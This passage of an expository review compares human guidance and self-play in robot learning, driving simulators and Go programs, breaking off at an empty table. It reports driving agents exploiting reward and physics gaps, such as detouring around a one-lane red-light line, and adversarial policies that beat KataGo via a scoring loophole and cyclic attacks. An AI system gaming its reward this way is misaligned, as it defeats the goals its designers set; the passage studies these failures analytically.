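3. Everything that happens goes into a general store of experience. The steps under human control also go into the demonstration store.
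4. The learner draws a mixture from both stores and updates its policy and its critic. The robot then tries again.

The learner can use the human's actions because its method is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its own policy didn't choose. The learner also gets a reward for completing the task, so it doesn't simply copy the person. If a correction doesn't help complete the task, the critic can learn to give it a low value. This matters because corrections are often poor, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found.

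*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes when people have to step in during HIL-SERL training. They step in when the robot's movements shrink until it only wobbles around one spot, or when the critic's wrong estimates send it steadily away from the target. They also step in when the robot is exploring normally but is about to hit something or is already jammed against the target.

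Liu and colleagues also tested SERL, an earlier version of the system without human takeovers. Even with 20 demonstrations, SERL failed all 50 plug-insertion trials after eight minutes of training and all 50 spoon-hanging trials after 35 minutes. It succeeded in 20 of 50 trials of inserting a USB connector. So practice after demonstrations isn't always enough, at least with a small network and this little training time.

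Their own system, AutoSERL, replaces the person with rules based on a single demonstration. If the robot's hand strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path, software guides it back toward a point farther along the path. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials of each of those three tasks after the same training time, though the starting positions never varied. Once an attempt succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the software stops intervening, because the demonstration may not be the best way to do the task and constant correction would keep the robot from finding a better one.

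A demonstrated path can't show a robot how to recover from mistakes that the demonstrator never made. In a later test by another group, a robot using AutoSERL closed its gripper beside a ring and missed it. The software returned the hand to the demonstrated path, which included no second attempt because the demonstrator hadn't missed, and the robot carried on to the destination with an empty gripper.

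### Software that takes over from the operator

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, tried to learn both when to intervene and how. UniIntervene watches an estimate Vₜ of how close the robot is to completing the task, where 0 is the start and 1 is success. It intervenes when progress has stalled for some time, which is also when people tended to take over in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study. In simplified form, its measure of trouble is

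R = (1 − Vₜ) × Σ γᵢ(ε − ΔVᵢ),

where ΔVᵢ is the change in the estimate at each recent step, ε is the progress expected per step, and the weights γᵢ are smaller for older steps. Suppose ε is 0.02, the robot has made no progress for ten steps, and all ten steps count equally. The sum is then 0.2. If the robot is 30% of the way through the task, R is 0.14. If it is 90% of the way through, R is only 0.02, so a pause during the final alignment is less likely to trigger an intervention.

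When R gets too high, UniIntervene searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation that turned out well. It uses the good state that followed as a goal, and a separate policy steers the robot toward it.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a real arm with five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, the robot succeeded in 81% of trials after training, and people controlled it for 34.3% of the training steps. Adding UniIntervene raised success to 88% and reduced human control by 57%, to 14.6% of steps. A clone of π0.5 trained on 20 demonstrations per task succeeded in 54% of trials.

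The reduction in human work is more convincing than the gain in success. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, 20 per task, so a difference of seven points could be chance. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, later compared the two systems on a partly different set of tasks, with 60 trials each. Both succeeded 83.67% of the time, while human control was 18.84% with UniIntervene and 54.03% with HIL-SERL.

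Even the amount of human control is hard to compare between studies. In HIL-SERL's whiteboard-wiping task, people controlled the robot for 30.5% of steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. The operator's habits and the details of the set-up evidently affect this share a lot.

UniIntervene++ chooses among three controllers: the robot's own policy, a routine that follows a demonstrated path, and a scripted plan for the task. It learns from experience which one works best at each point. It also regularly makes the robot work without help, because a system that always chose the reliable script could not detect that the robot had improved. The success rate reached 89.67%, with people in control for only 0.77% of steps.

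Much of the guidance remained, but it had mostly moved from the operator to the designers who wrote the script. People or software were in control for 56% of the training steps, and when the researchers removed the scripted plan on two tasks, the robot learned neither. If the script has no response to some kind of failure, the robot has to find one by itself or wait for a person.

### What the measures leave out about safety

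Deng and colleagues' two main measures are success after training and the share of training steps under human control. Neither shows how often the robot hit something, pressed too hard or damaged an object during training, so they can't be used to test whether human intervention makes training safer as well as faster, as researchers often suggest.

Suppose two robots each train for 10,000 steps, and people control each of them for 1,500 of those steps. One operator spends this time freeing a robot that keeps getting stuck harmlessly. The other prevents 20 collisions and is too late for three more. Both robots have an intervention rate of 15%. A fall in the rate is also ambiguous, because the robot may be behaving better or the system may have become less likely to react.

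Lin and colleagues report that people took over from UniIntervene++ mostly early in training, when the robot could get into unsafe states. They give no count of those states or the harm that followed. Kowshik and colleagues likewise focus on success rates and hours of practice. A study of safety would also need to record collisions, excessive forces, dropped or broken objects and emergency stops, preferably per hour of training.

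UniIntervene's estimate of progress has a related gap. To train it, the researchers labeled each moment of a successful attempt with a value that rose steadily from 0 to 1, and every moment of a failed attempt with 0. A successful attempt that scraped the table therefore got the same kind of labels as a clean one. R also stays low as long as the robot keeps making progress, so the system has the same weakness as a human supervisor who reacts only when progress stalls. Deng and colleagues say that people remain important for rare or unsafe failures, but a person has to notice these failures without much help from the software.

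### Exploring the states that a cautious policy avoids

A robot can also practise inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. This saves time and avoids real damage, but the predictions are unreliable where the model has little data, and a policy may learn to exploit the errors. Researchers usually guard against this by penalising the policy for entering states where the model is uncertain, a form of the pessimism used in offline reinforcement learning.

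Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that if the cautious policy also collects the real data, it avoids the uncertain states there too. The model never gets better at predicting them, so they stay uncertain and the policy keeps avoiding them. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that it can happen without a bad first experience. A push or a delayed movement may later put the robot in one of those states anyway.

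The researchers express this with a ratio, similar to the concentrability coefficient, that compares the states the robot visits while recovering from a disturbance with those it visits in normal operation. If recovery takes the robot to states that the cautious policy never visits, the ratio is infinite, and the model can be accurate in normal operation but badly wrong during recovery.

Their method, RECON, separates the two jobs. A cautious main policy does the task, and a second policy, the *explorer*, collects data. In the world model, they receive different rewards:

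- main policy: D − 10U
- explorer: D + 10UG

D measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's demonstrations. U measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several versions of the model differ. G, which runs from 0 to 1, estimates whether the main policy could recover. To calculate it, the software runs the explorer in the world model for a while, then the main policy for five more steps. G is high if the behaviour resembles the expert's again by the end.

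Suppose D is 0.5 in three places. The first is familiar, with a U of 0.005 and a G of 0.9. The other two are unfamiliar, and U is 0.03 in both. Recovery looks likely from one, where G is 0.9, and unlikely from the other, where G is 0.1. The main policy gets 0.45 in the familiar place and 0.20 in the other two, so it stays in the familiar place. The explorer gets about 0.55 in the familiar place, 0.77 where recovery looks likely and 0.53 where it looks unlikely, so it heads for the unfamiliar place from which the main policy can probably return.

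During data collection, the two policies take turns. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 15 periods of ten steps each, and the main policy acts for the rest. After training, only the main policy remains.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an earlier method with the same kind of cautious policy but no explorer. Both methods had the same demonstrations and amount of practice. The table gives success rates for six simulated tasks, under normal conditions and with a delay in the robot's movements that was absent from training.

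| Task | CMIL, normal | RECON, normal | CMIL, delayed | RECON, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 41.3% | 100% | 30.3% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 40.0% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 44.2% |
| Close a tap | 30.0% | 70.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Press a handle | 75.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Use a hammer | 0% | 2.5% | 8.3% | 26.3% |

In the point maze, the CMIL agent tended to drift into a wall on one of the turns, an area its training data covered poorly. The RECON explorer had spent more time near the expert's path there, so the main policy could learn how to return to it. When the researchers removed G, they rewarded the explorer for uncertainty alone, though much of what is unfamiliar has nothing to do with the task. Performance then got worse later in training, most clearly in the point maze and a running task.

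RECON sometimes did worse than CMIL. With sudden pushes, its success rate was 92.6% against CMIL's 100% at opening the drawer, and 3.9% against 10.0% with the hammer. Some figures are also odd, such as better results with a delay than without one. The researchers trained each method only three times per task, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

All of these tests took place in simulators, where a wrong estimate of G does no physical damage. On a real robot, the explorer would deliberately enter states where the world model is uncertain, relying on that same model's prediction that it could get out. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that predicted recovery matched the results of simulated trials fairly well, but they acknowledge that such estimates need to become more reliable, especially far from the existing data. G also measures only whether the robot gets back to expert-like behaviour,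 so a robot that knocks over a glass on the way could still score well.

The explorer stays close to the demonstrations by design. It can collect data from states near the expert's path that a skilled demonstrator never needed to visit. ALVINN drove off the road because its training data lacked states like these. The explorer gets little or no extra reward for finding a better route if that route is far from the expert's path or if the main policy doesn't yet know how to return from it.

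## Driving simulations with much, little and no human data

The states a driving agent reaches depend on other drivers as well as on its own actions. Recordings of human traffic contain few near-misses, and practising them with real cars would be dangerous, so researchers use simulators. To control the other drivers in a simulator, designers can replay recordings of human drivers, write rules, or use *self-play*, in which the other drivers are copies of the agent.

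In self-play, the traffic changes as the copies of the agent learn. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), this produces many dangerous encounters that rarely appear in human recordings.

### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres without a human example

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. They used eight synthetic maps, which the software randomly stretched and flipped, with up to 150 road users at a time. Each road user started at a random position and orientation on the road and had to reach a random destination. Training therefore routinely included badly placed vehicles, a situation that ALVINN's designer had to add by synthesising camera views.

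The reward covered reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, with penalties for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and accelerating harshly. The weights on these terms varied at random between road users, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Each agent observed only its own weights, so it had to cope with nearby road users whose weights were hidden from it.

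A full training run took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. Some skills came late, such as merging when an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. In a test of this, cars in the far lane still sometimes failed to merge after 3 million kilometres of training, but they merged reliably after 90 million.

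Self-directed practice can also become repetitive. Once the agents drove well, most of their experience was driving straight between junctions. The software therefore discarded up to 80% of the steps, keeping those where an action had turned out noticeably better or worse than expected.

The policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, two of them built from recorded human traffic, without training on data from any of the three. On one, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, the scene began with a collision already under way or the benchmark's own traffic drove into the policy's car. The researchers were judging their own system, but even all 187 collisions amount to only 0.4% of scenes.

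In long simulated drives, the policy averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The simulated figure needs more caution because the test only measures how the policy drives among copies of itself. Those copies controlled every other car, with their settings adjusted to put safety first.

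### Conventions that only the copies share

When two cars meet on a narrow road, they can both keep left or both keep right. Either choice earns the same reward for arriving without a collision, so copies of an agent that train together in self-play may settle on either habit. One of them could then collide with a human driver who has the other habit. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

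GIGAFLOW encouraged humanlike driving through its reward, which needed nine individually tuned terms. The alternative is to keep the reward simple and penalise the agent for driving unlike people. Human-Regularized PPO did this in 2024 using a small amount of driving data, while SPACeR used a large model trained on a full dataset of human traffic. Neither established how little human data would be enough.

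### Thirty minutes of human driving as an anchor

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured this directly. Their agent earned +1 for getting within two metres of its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing otherwise. The reward did not mention lanes, speed or comfort. Training had two stages:

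1. Train a clone on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving by the people at the wheel of Waymo's data-collection cars. Then freeze it. This clone is the *anchor*.
2. Train a new agent from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a penalty for departing from the anchor.

The second stage minimises

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ × E[D(τ, π)],

where θ stands for the weights of the agent's network and L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The anchor is τ, the agent's policy is π, and λ, fixed at 0.075, sets the strength of the penalty. E is the average over the situations that the agent gets into during its own driving. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

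D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a | o) log(τ(a | o) / π(a | o)),

where o is what the agent observes and the sum runs over all actions a. In words, the agent should earn as much reward as it can, but it pays a charge wherever it makes the human clone's likely actions unlikely.

Suppose the anchor would brake 80% of the time and keep driving otherwise. An agent that does the same receives no penalty. If it brakes half the time, D is 0.19 and the penalty is about 0.01. If it brakes only 1% of the time, D is 3.2 and the penalty is 0.24.

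The formula penalizes an agent much less for adding actions the anchor never takes than for dropping actions it does take. If the anchor always brakes, an agent that brakes half the time and swerves the other half receives a penalty of only about 0.05, but the penalty for never braking would be infinite. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent, this one can do things the anchor never would if the reward outweighs the penalty.

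As in DAgger, the guidance applies to the learner's own states, but here it comes from a clone whose training data may include nothing similar. The formula does not reduce the penalty where the clone has little data. The clone also drove poorly. Trained on 30 minutes of data, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes. The agent anchored to it did so in 96.8%, so most of the agent's skill must have come from practice.

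### Fewer collisions, at a price

The main test used 10,000 scenes held out from training. The agent controlled one car while all the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the agent was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. SMART, the imitation system, was trained on much more human data and had additional training in simulation.

| Training | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived cleanly |
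|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

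Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions to a third of the rate for self-play alone, and to less than half the rate for imitation. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. Agents trained with both self-play and human data left more room, gave way more often and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for self-play alone. Later rewards are discounted, so agents trained by self-play alone have an incentive to finish quickly.

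But anchored agents left the road about twice as often at every data size. With 30 minutes of data, this cancelled almost all of the gain from fewer collisions, so the share of clean arrivals barely changed. One possible cause is that the anchor passed on human paths that clip the simulator's road edges. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives in the simulator, 0.8% counted as leaving the road, and 1.2% did so once the software had rounded the movements to actions the agent could take.

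With only 10 minutes of data, total collisions were higher than for self-play alone. The increase came entirely from collisions that were not the agent's fault, which rose from 0.6% to 2.5% of scenes. Replayed drivers don't react, so an agent that drives more slowly than the original car may be hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in reality. The agent may also have behaved in ways no driver could have anticipated, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

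Other results suggest that replayed traffic is an imperfect substitute for human drivers. Agents trained directly against replays had at-fault collision rates of only 0.2 to 0.3% in the replay test, but did worse than self-play agents when they drove among copies of themselves. In 200 especially interactive scenes, an anchor based on 3 hours of data reduced at-fault collisions with replayed traffic from 4.9% to 2.8%. When the other cars followed simple rules and could at least brake, the anchor reduced the rate only from 3.8% to 3.6%. The imitation system's rate with replayed traffic was 2.7%, so the anchored agents had little or no advantage over it in these harder scenes.

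Training also used a good deal of human input beyond the "30 minutes". Every run, including self-play alone, started from recorded scenes, which supplied the roads and each road user's starting position and destination. The destination was wherever the real road user had ended up. The largest runs used 50,000 nine-second scenes, taken from 125 hours of human traffic. The agents never copied most of those drivers, but they started training from positions the drivers had reached. The number of scenes mattered more than the amount of driving the anchor copied. With the 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions fell from 14% with 10 scenes to 0.7% with 50,000.

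### A red light that covered only one lane

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a detailed map of the city, with no human driving data. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, had far less practice, and scored much lower on the same benchmarks. The researchers then watched recordings of the failures to find out why.

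In their simulator, a red light was a coloured line across only the lane entering the junction, and an agent lost reward for crossing it. The policy learned to steer into the oncoming lane, go around the end of the line and drive through the junction on red. It lost no reward for doing this, although it is more dangerous than running the light in its own lane.

Of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, about 16% were of this kind. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. The benchmark penalised any car that was not yet fully inside the junction at that moment, but the training reward did not. This was also a mismatch between the training reward and the benchmark, but the policy was not exploiting a loophole.

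The detour seems to have come from a gap in the reward rather than from too little exploration. Recordings of ordinary drivers would not have suggested it, so a clone would have been unlikely to try it. In self-play, the policy drove into the oncoming lane, where the gap let it avoid a penalty, and training strengthened the behaviour. More practice with the same reward could have made the policy better at it. The designers are responsible for the gap and could close it by penalising any car that drives through a junction on red, whichever lane it came from. It is unclear why GIGAFLOW's policy ran very few red lights, since Sisask and colleagues believe its reward worked in much the same way.

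Agents in an earlier version exploited another flaw, in the simulated physics. They took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible in reality, until the researchers limited the tyres' grip.

The Tartu policy also shows how copies of a policy can cooperate without learning the rules of the road. Its reward included nothing about giving way at the lines that mark a minor road. The researchers staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, both controlled by the policy. The cars never collided, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way, when the other car should have. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. This works between copies because each behaves as the other's training partners did, but human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait.

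It also behaved inconsistently toward pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing and drove in front of 15% of those already walking across. The researchers could add a penalty for failing to stop, but they have not found a general rule for giving way at a line that the software could score. They suggest learning this from human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did. Demonstrations have an advantage over rewards here because a driver can give way correctly without anyone defining what that means.

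### Replacing the human teacher with a trained agent

All these policies receive exact positions of cars and lanes. Training a policy by trial and error on camera images takes much more computation, since the simulator has to draw every view. *DriveZero* (2026), a report by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, avoids this by training two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher is trained by reinforcement learning on exact positions. The student sees only camera images and learns to reproduce the teacher's planned paths, so it is still a clone, but of a program instead of a human driver.

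The teacher started with random weights and never copied a person, but its practice began in about 920,000 recorded scenes, with goals taken from where the human driver went next. Most of the other cars followed simple rules or repeated their recorded movements. The designers wrote a reward in which one part multiplies six scores for safety, rule-following and comfort, so a zero on any score makes that part zero.

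On a benchmark with a maximum of 100, students trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.61, slightly below the 93.92 of students trained on human paths. The score rose to 94.41 when the team gave the teacher new goals in the same scenes. A recording shows only what one driver did on one occasion. If the driver went straight on, the teacher can supply an example of turning left from the same position.

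The student's camera images still came from places where a human-driven car had been, so it learned new paths out of those places but not what the road looks like after its own mistakes. The team partly filled this gap with 237,000 simulated scenes. On a second benchmark, the score fell by 1.8 points for ordinary starting positions and rose by 8.3 for displaced ones. Pomerleau had used shifted images to address the same kind of gap on a much smaller scale.

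With the simulated scenes, the student scored 95.3 on the first benchmark and the human driver 94.8. The student led because it made more progress, scoring 92.5 against 87.5. Its lead doesn't mean that it was safer, since it scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions and the human had a perfect score. *DriveZero* illustrates the difference in progress with scenes in which the driver hesitates or stays put although the road looks clear. A driver who waits for a reason that the benchmark doesn't record would also lose points.

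The team has also put the teacher, but not the camera-based student, in control of a small fleet of real vehicles. The team used self-play for this version because rule-based traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do. The evidence so far is a demonstration on a crowded city road, which can't establish a crash rate.

### Generating the hazards

Recorded scenes contain few of the situations that matter most for safety. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps only the maps from its recordings and generates everything else. The software, built at the company Applied Intuition, gives cars random starting positions and destinations. It also adds scripted hazards, including construction zones, crashed vehicles, parked cars and pedestrians who step out between crossings. The scripted traffic is also meant to keep the policy from adapting only to copies of itself.

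The policy scored 94.19 on a benchmark of ordinary driving, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8. On InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult scenes, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system. InterPlan's categories include construction zones, accident sites and pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so the test included several hazards that the designers had already scripted in the generator. Wu and colleagues credit this resemblance for the result. The result shows that designers can add training data for hazards they have thought of, but it is weaker evidence about hazards missing from both the generator and the test.

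The policy did generalise in one unexpected way, to driving on the left. A version trained only on American maps drove about as realistically in Singapore as one whose training had included Singapore. It had learned to follow the lane directions given in the map, so it could adopt a local convention it had never practised, as long as the map showed those directions correctly.

A version trained on five synthetic towns also performed nearly as well as versions trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. This seems to conflict with Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that the number of scenes made a large difference. A likely explanation is that Cornelisse and colleagues' agents always started a given scene from the same recorded positions, whereas Wu and colleagues' software kept generating new situations on each map. Performance seems to depend on how varied the training situations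 are, and that variety doesn't have to come from recordings.

### The human choices that remain

People still made these choices for each system:

| System | Human driving copied | Where training began | Other road users | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | None | Random positions on synthetic maps | Copies with varied priorities | Hand-written terms with random weights |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes to 30 hours | Recorded positions and destinations | Copies | +1 for arrival, −1 for a collision or leaving the road |
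| Tartu policy | None | Random positions on a city map | Copies, parked cars and scripted pedestrians | Hand-written terms, most with random weights |
| DriveZero's teacher | None | Recorded scenes and goals | Mostly rule-based or replayed | Hand-written penalties and quality scores |
| TerraZero | None | Random positions on mostly real maps | Copies and scripted hazards | Hand-written terms with random weights |

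GIGAFLOW simulated pedestrians with the same equations of motion as cars, so its cars never practised around someone who could stop instantly and step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and goals, also without human demonstrations. Designers can correct such a problem once they notice it.

Wu and colleagues list emergency vehicles among the road users they would like to add to their simulator, so it currently has the gap described in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' ambulance example. Self-play won't fill this gap, because it adds only copies of the car. Recordings of real traffic would include a few ambulances even if no designer had thought of them. But Cornelisse and colleagues' agents observe other vehicles only as moving rectangles with a size, direction and speed, so an ambulance with its siren on would look to them like any other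 van.

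## Go programs: self-play and the positions that defeat it

Several of the driving failures came from a reward or a simulator that left something out. Go has exact rules and a single goal, and a program can simulate it perfectly. If a program that learned Go by self-play still has a blind spot, its designers can't have caused it by misdescribing the game. Some of the best Go programs first learned from human games and others did not, so Go also allows an unusually clear comparison of the two approaches.

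Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty areas, or *eyes*, normally can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

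### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion. According to its developer, DeepMind (2017), the early versions began by training on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. They then improved through self-play. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games and started from random moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how it learned:

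1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning.
2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of the game.
3. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the program plays more games.

AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion. The two programs differed in more than their use of human games. Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* points out that Zero also looked ahead during its practice games, while the older program did so only in matches. DeepMind separately trained a network of Zero's design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than Zero's own network did, but it played worse.

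A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that Zero also came to prefer some previously unknown corner sequences. A program that only copied human games would have had no examples of them. This fits the later rise in novel moves among professionals and is good evidence that self-play can fill gaps left by human guides.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any human. For the first 117 days of its main 2020 training run, it used no outside game data, according to the project's training history.

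In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the *adversary*, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

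The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weaker version and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the latest network, they gradually let KataGo search further ahead.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but it used a trick that many Go players would reject. It left a few doomed stones inside KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, ending the game. The computer scoring rules counted those stones as alive, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. Human players would have agreed that the stones were dead and removed them. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that the adversary would still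 lose under realistic scoring.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost by the rules it was set to follow. They argued that it had trained on these rules more than on any others, received them as an input, and had its options for human-style scoring switched off. They also removed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

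### The ring that KataGo thinks is safe

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring, usually around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring but does nothing until it is too late, and it loses too many stones to recover. Researchers call this a *cyclic attack*.

KataGo's strength depends partly on how many positions it examines (*visits*, to Go programmers) before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games to the adversary.

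During these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This is a blind spot in the full sense, because a rule for requesting help when confidence fell would have triggered too late.

The adversary is a poor player in other respects, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary convincingly in a game recorded in *Human games*, part of the researchers' collection of game records. The adversary's success against KataGo therefore came from one specific weakness in KataGo's play.

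Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was predicting its opponents' replies with KataGo's network, and a person could adapt better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer assistance. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

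### Why self-play missed it

KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. The network passes information between neighbouring points on the board, one step per layer, so an easy way to count is to add up liberties while passing the total along the group. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the count can go round and include the same liberties again, so a group with five liberties might look as if it had ten. In Wu's tests, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if he left the stones inside it surrounded.

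A correct method would be harder to learn and would rarely help in ordinary games. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings appear naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. He was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the lack of examples together explained most of the problem.

Self-play can also keep such a mistake hidden. Trying an overrated option again normally corrects the overestimate, as with Denrell and March's learners, but in self-play both sides use the same network. If the network overrates the ring's safety, the side that owns the ring doesn't defend it, and the other side doesn't try to capture it. The ring survives, which seems to confirm that it was safe.

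Searching ahead should expose the mistake, but the same network guides the search. At each of its own turns, KataGo's search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c)),

where V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions reached through that move, P(c) is the probability that the network gives the move, N is the number of positions examined so far from the current one, and n(c) is the number reached through c. The constant α controls how much the search explores.

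With α = 1 and N = 4,096, an untried move to which the network gives a probability of 10% gets a bonus of 6.4. One with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.064, so the search may never try it. If it does, the network may still evaluate the resulting position incorrectly. More search helps because the bonus grows with N, but the program has to search deep enough to reach the capture.

This gap belongs mainly to the agent, because the agent could have exposed the error by playing different moves in self-play. The rules, the reward and the empty starting board were all correct. Human games would hardly have helped, because recordings of professionals leave out nearly the same positions. According to Wu, a notable case comes up only once every few years in top professional play. Human players can still handle a ring when they see one, because they can count its liberties.

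### Starting positions chosen by people

The KataGo project used human-chosen positions to repair weaknesses before anyone discovered the cyclic attack. One weakness was the "flying dagger", a long and complicated opening sequence associated with the professional Mi Yuting. *Experimental Neural Nets*, a KataGo release note, describes networks trained partly on positions from human games and other outside sources. Those sources supplied 5 to 10% of the starting positions, and occasionally a hint that made the search examine a good but unexpected move. KataGo still played every game against itself, so it found its own replies to the positions people had chosen.

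KataGo's developers hoped that the new networks would understand the flying dagger much better and cope with a wider range of opponents, but had not yet tested this. Some of the new networks may have been slightly weaker in games against earlier ones, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely arise in self-play. A developer who looked only at those results could have concluded that the repair made the program worse. KataGo's current description is a little more positive, reporting mild benefits against some opponents and noticeable ones when people use the program to analyse human games.

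Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an earlier experiment that went further, training a version of KataGo to analyse problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classic collection of Go problems. About 70% of its games started from positions in that problem, most of them taken from earlier human solutions or from lines of play that the program itself preferred. The developers weren't sure it could learn the problem, because Go programs were known to misjudge large fights and unusual shapes. Rings involve both, but nobody had yet trained an opponent to look for them.

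In December 2022, after the cyclic attack became known, the project began starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring on the board. It later raised this to a few tenths of a percent and added positions that online players had found. Within two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in how the network judged many of these positions. The original adversary eventually lost all 50 of its games against a network that used only 32 visits.

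### Attacks on the repaired programs

That defence worked only against the adversary it was built for. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later KataGo networks and two other defences.

One of these was to train KataGo against the latest adversary, then train the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeat this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time, and it still beat those from earlier rounds.

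The other defence used a different type of network, a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This might avoid the problem if it came from passing information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

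The table shows how each program did against adversaries trained to beat it.

| Program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
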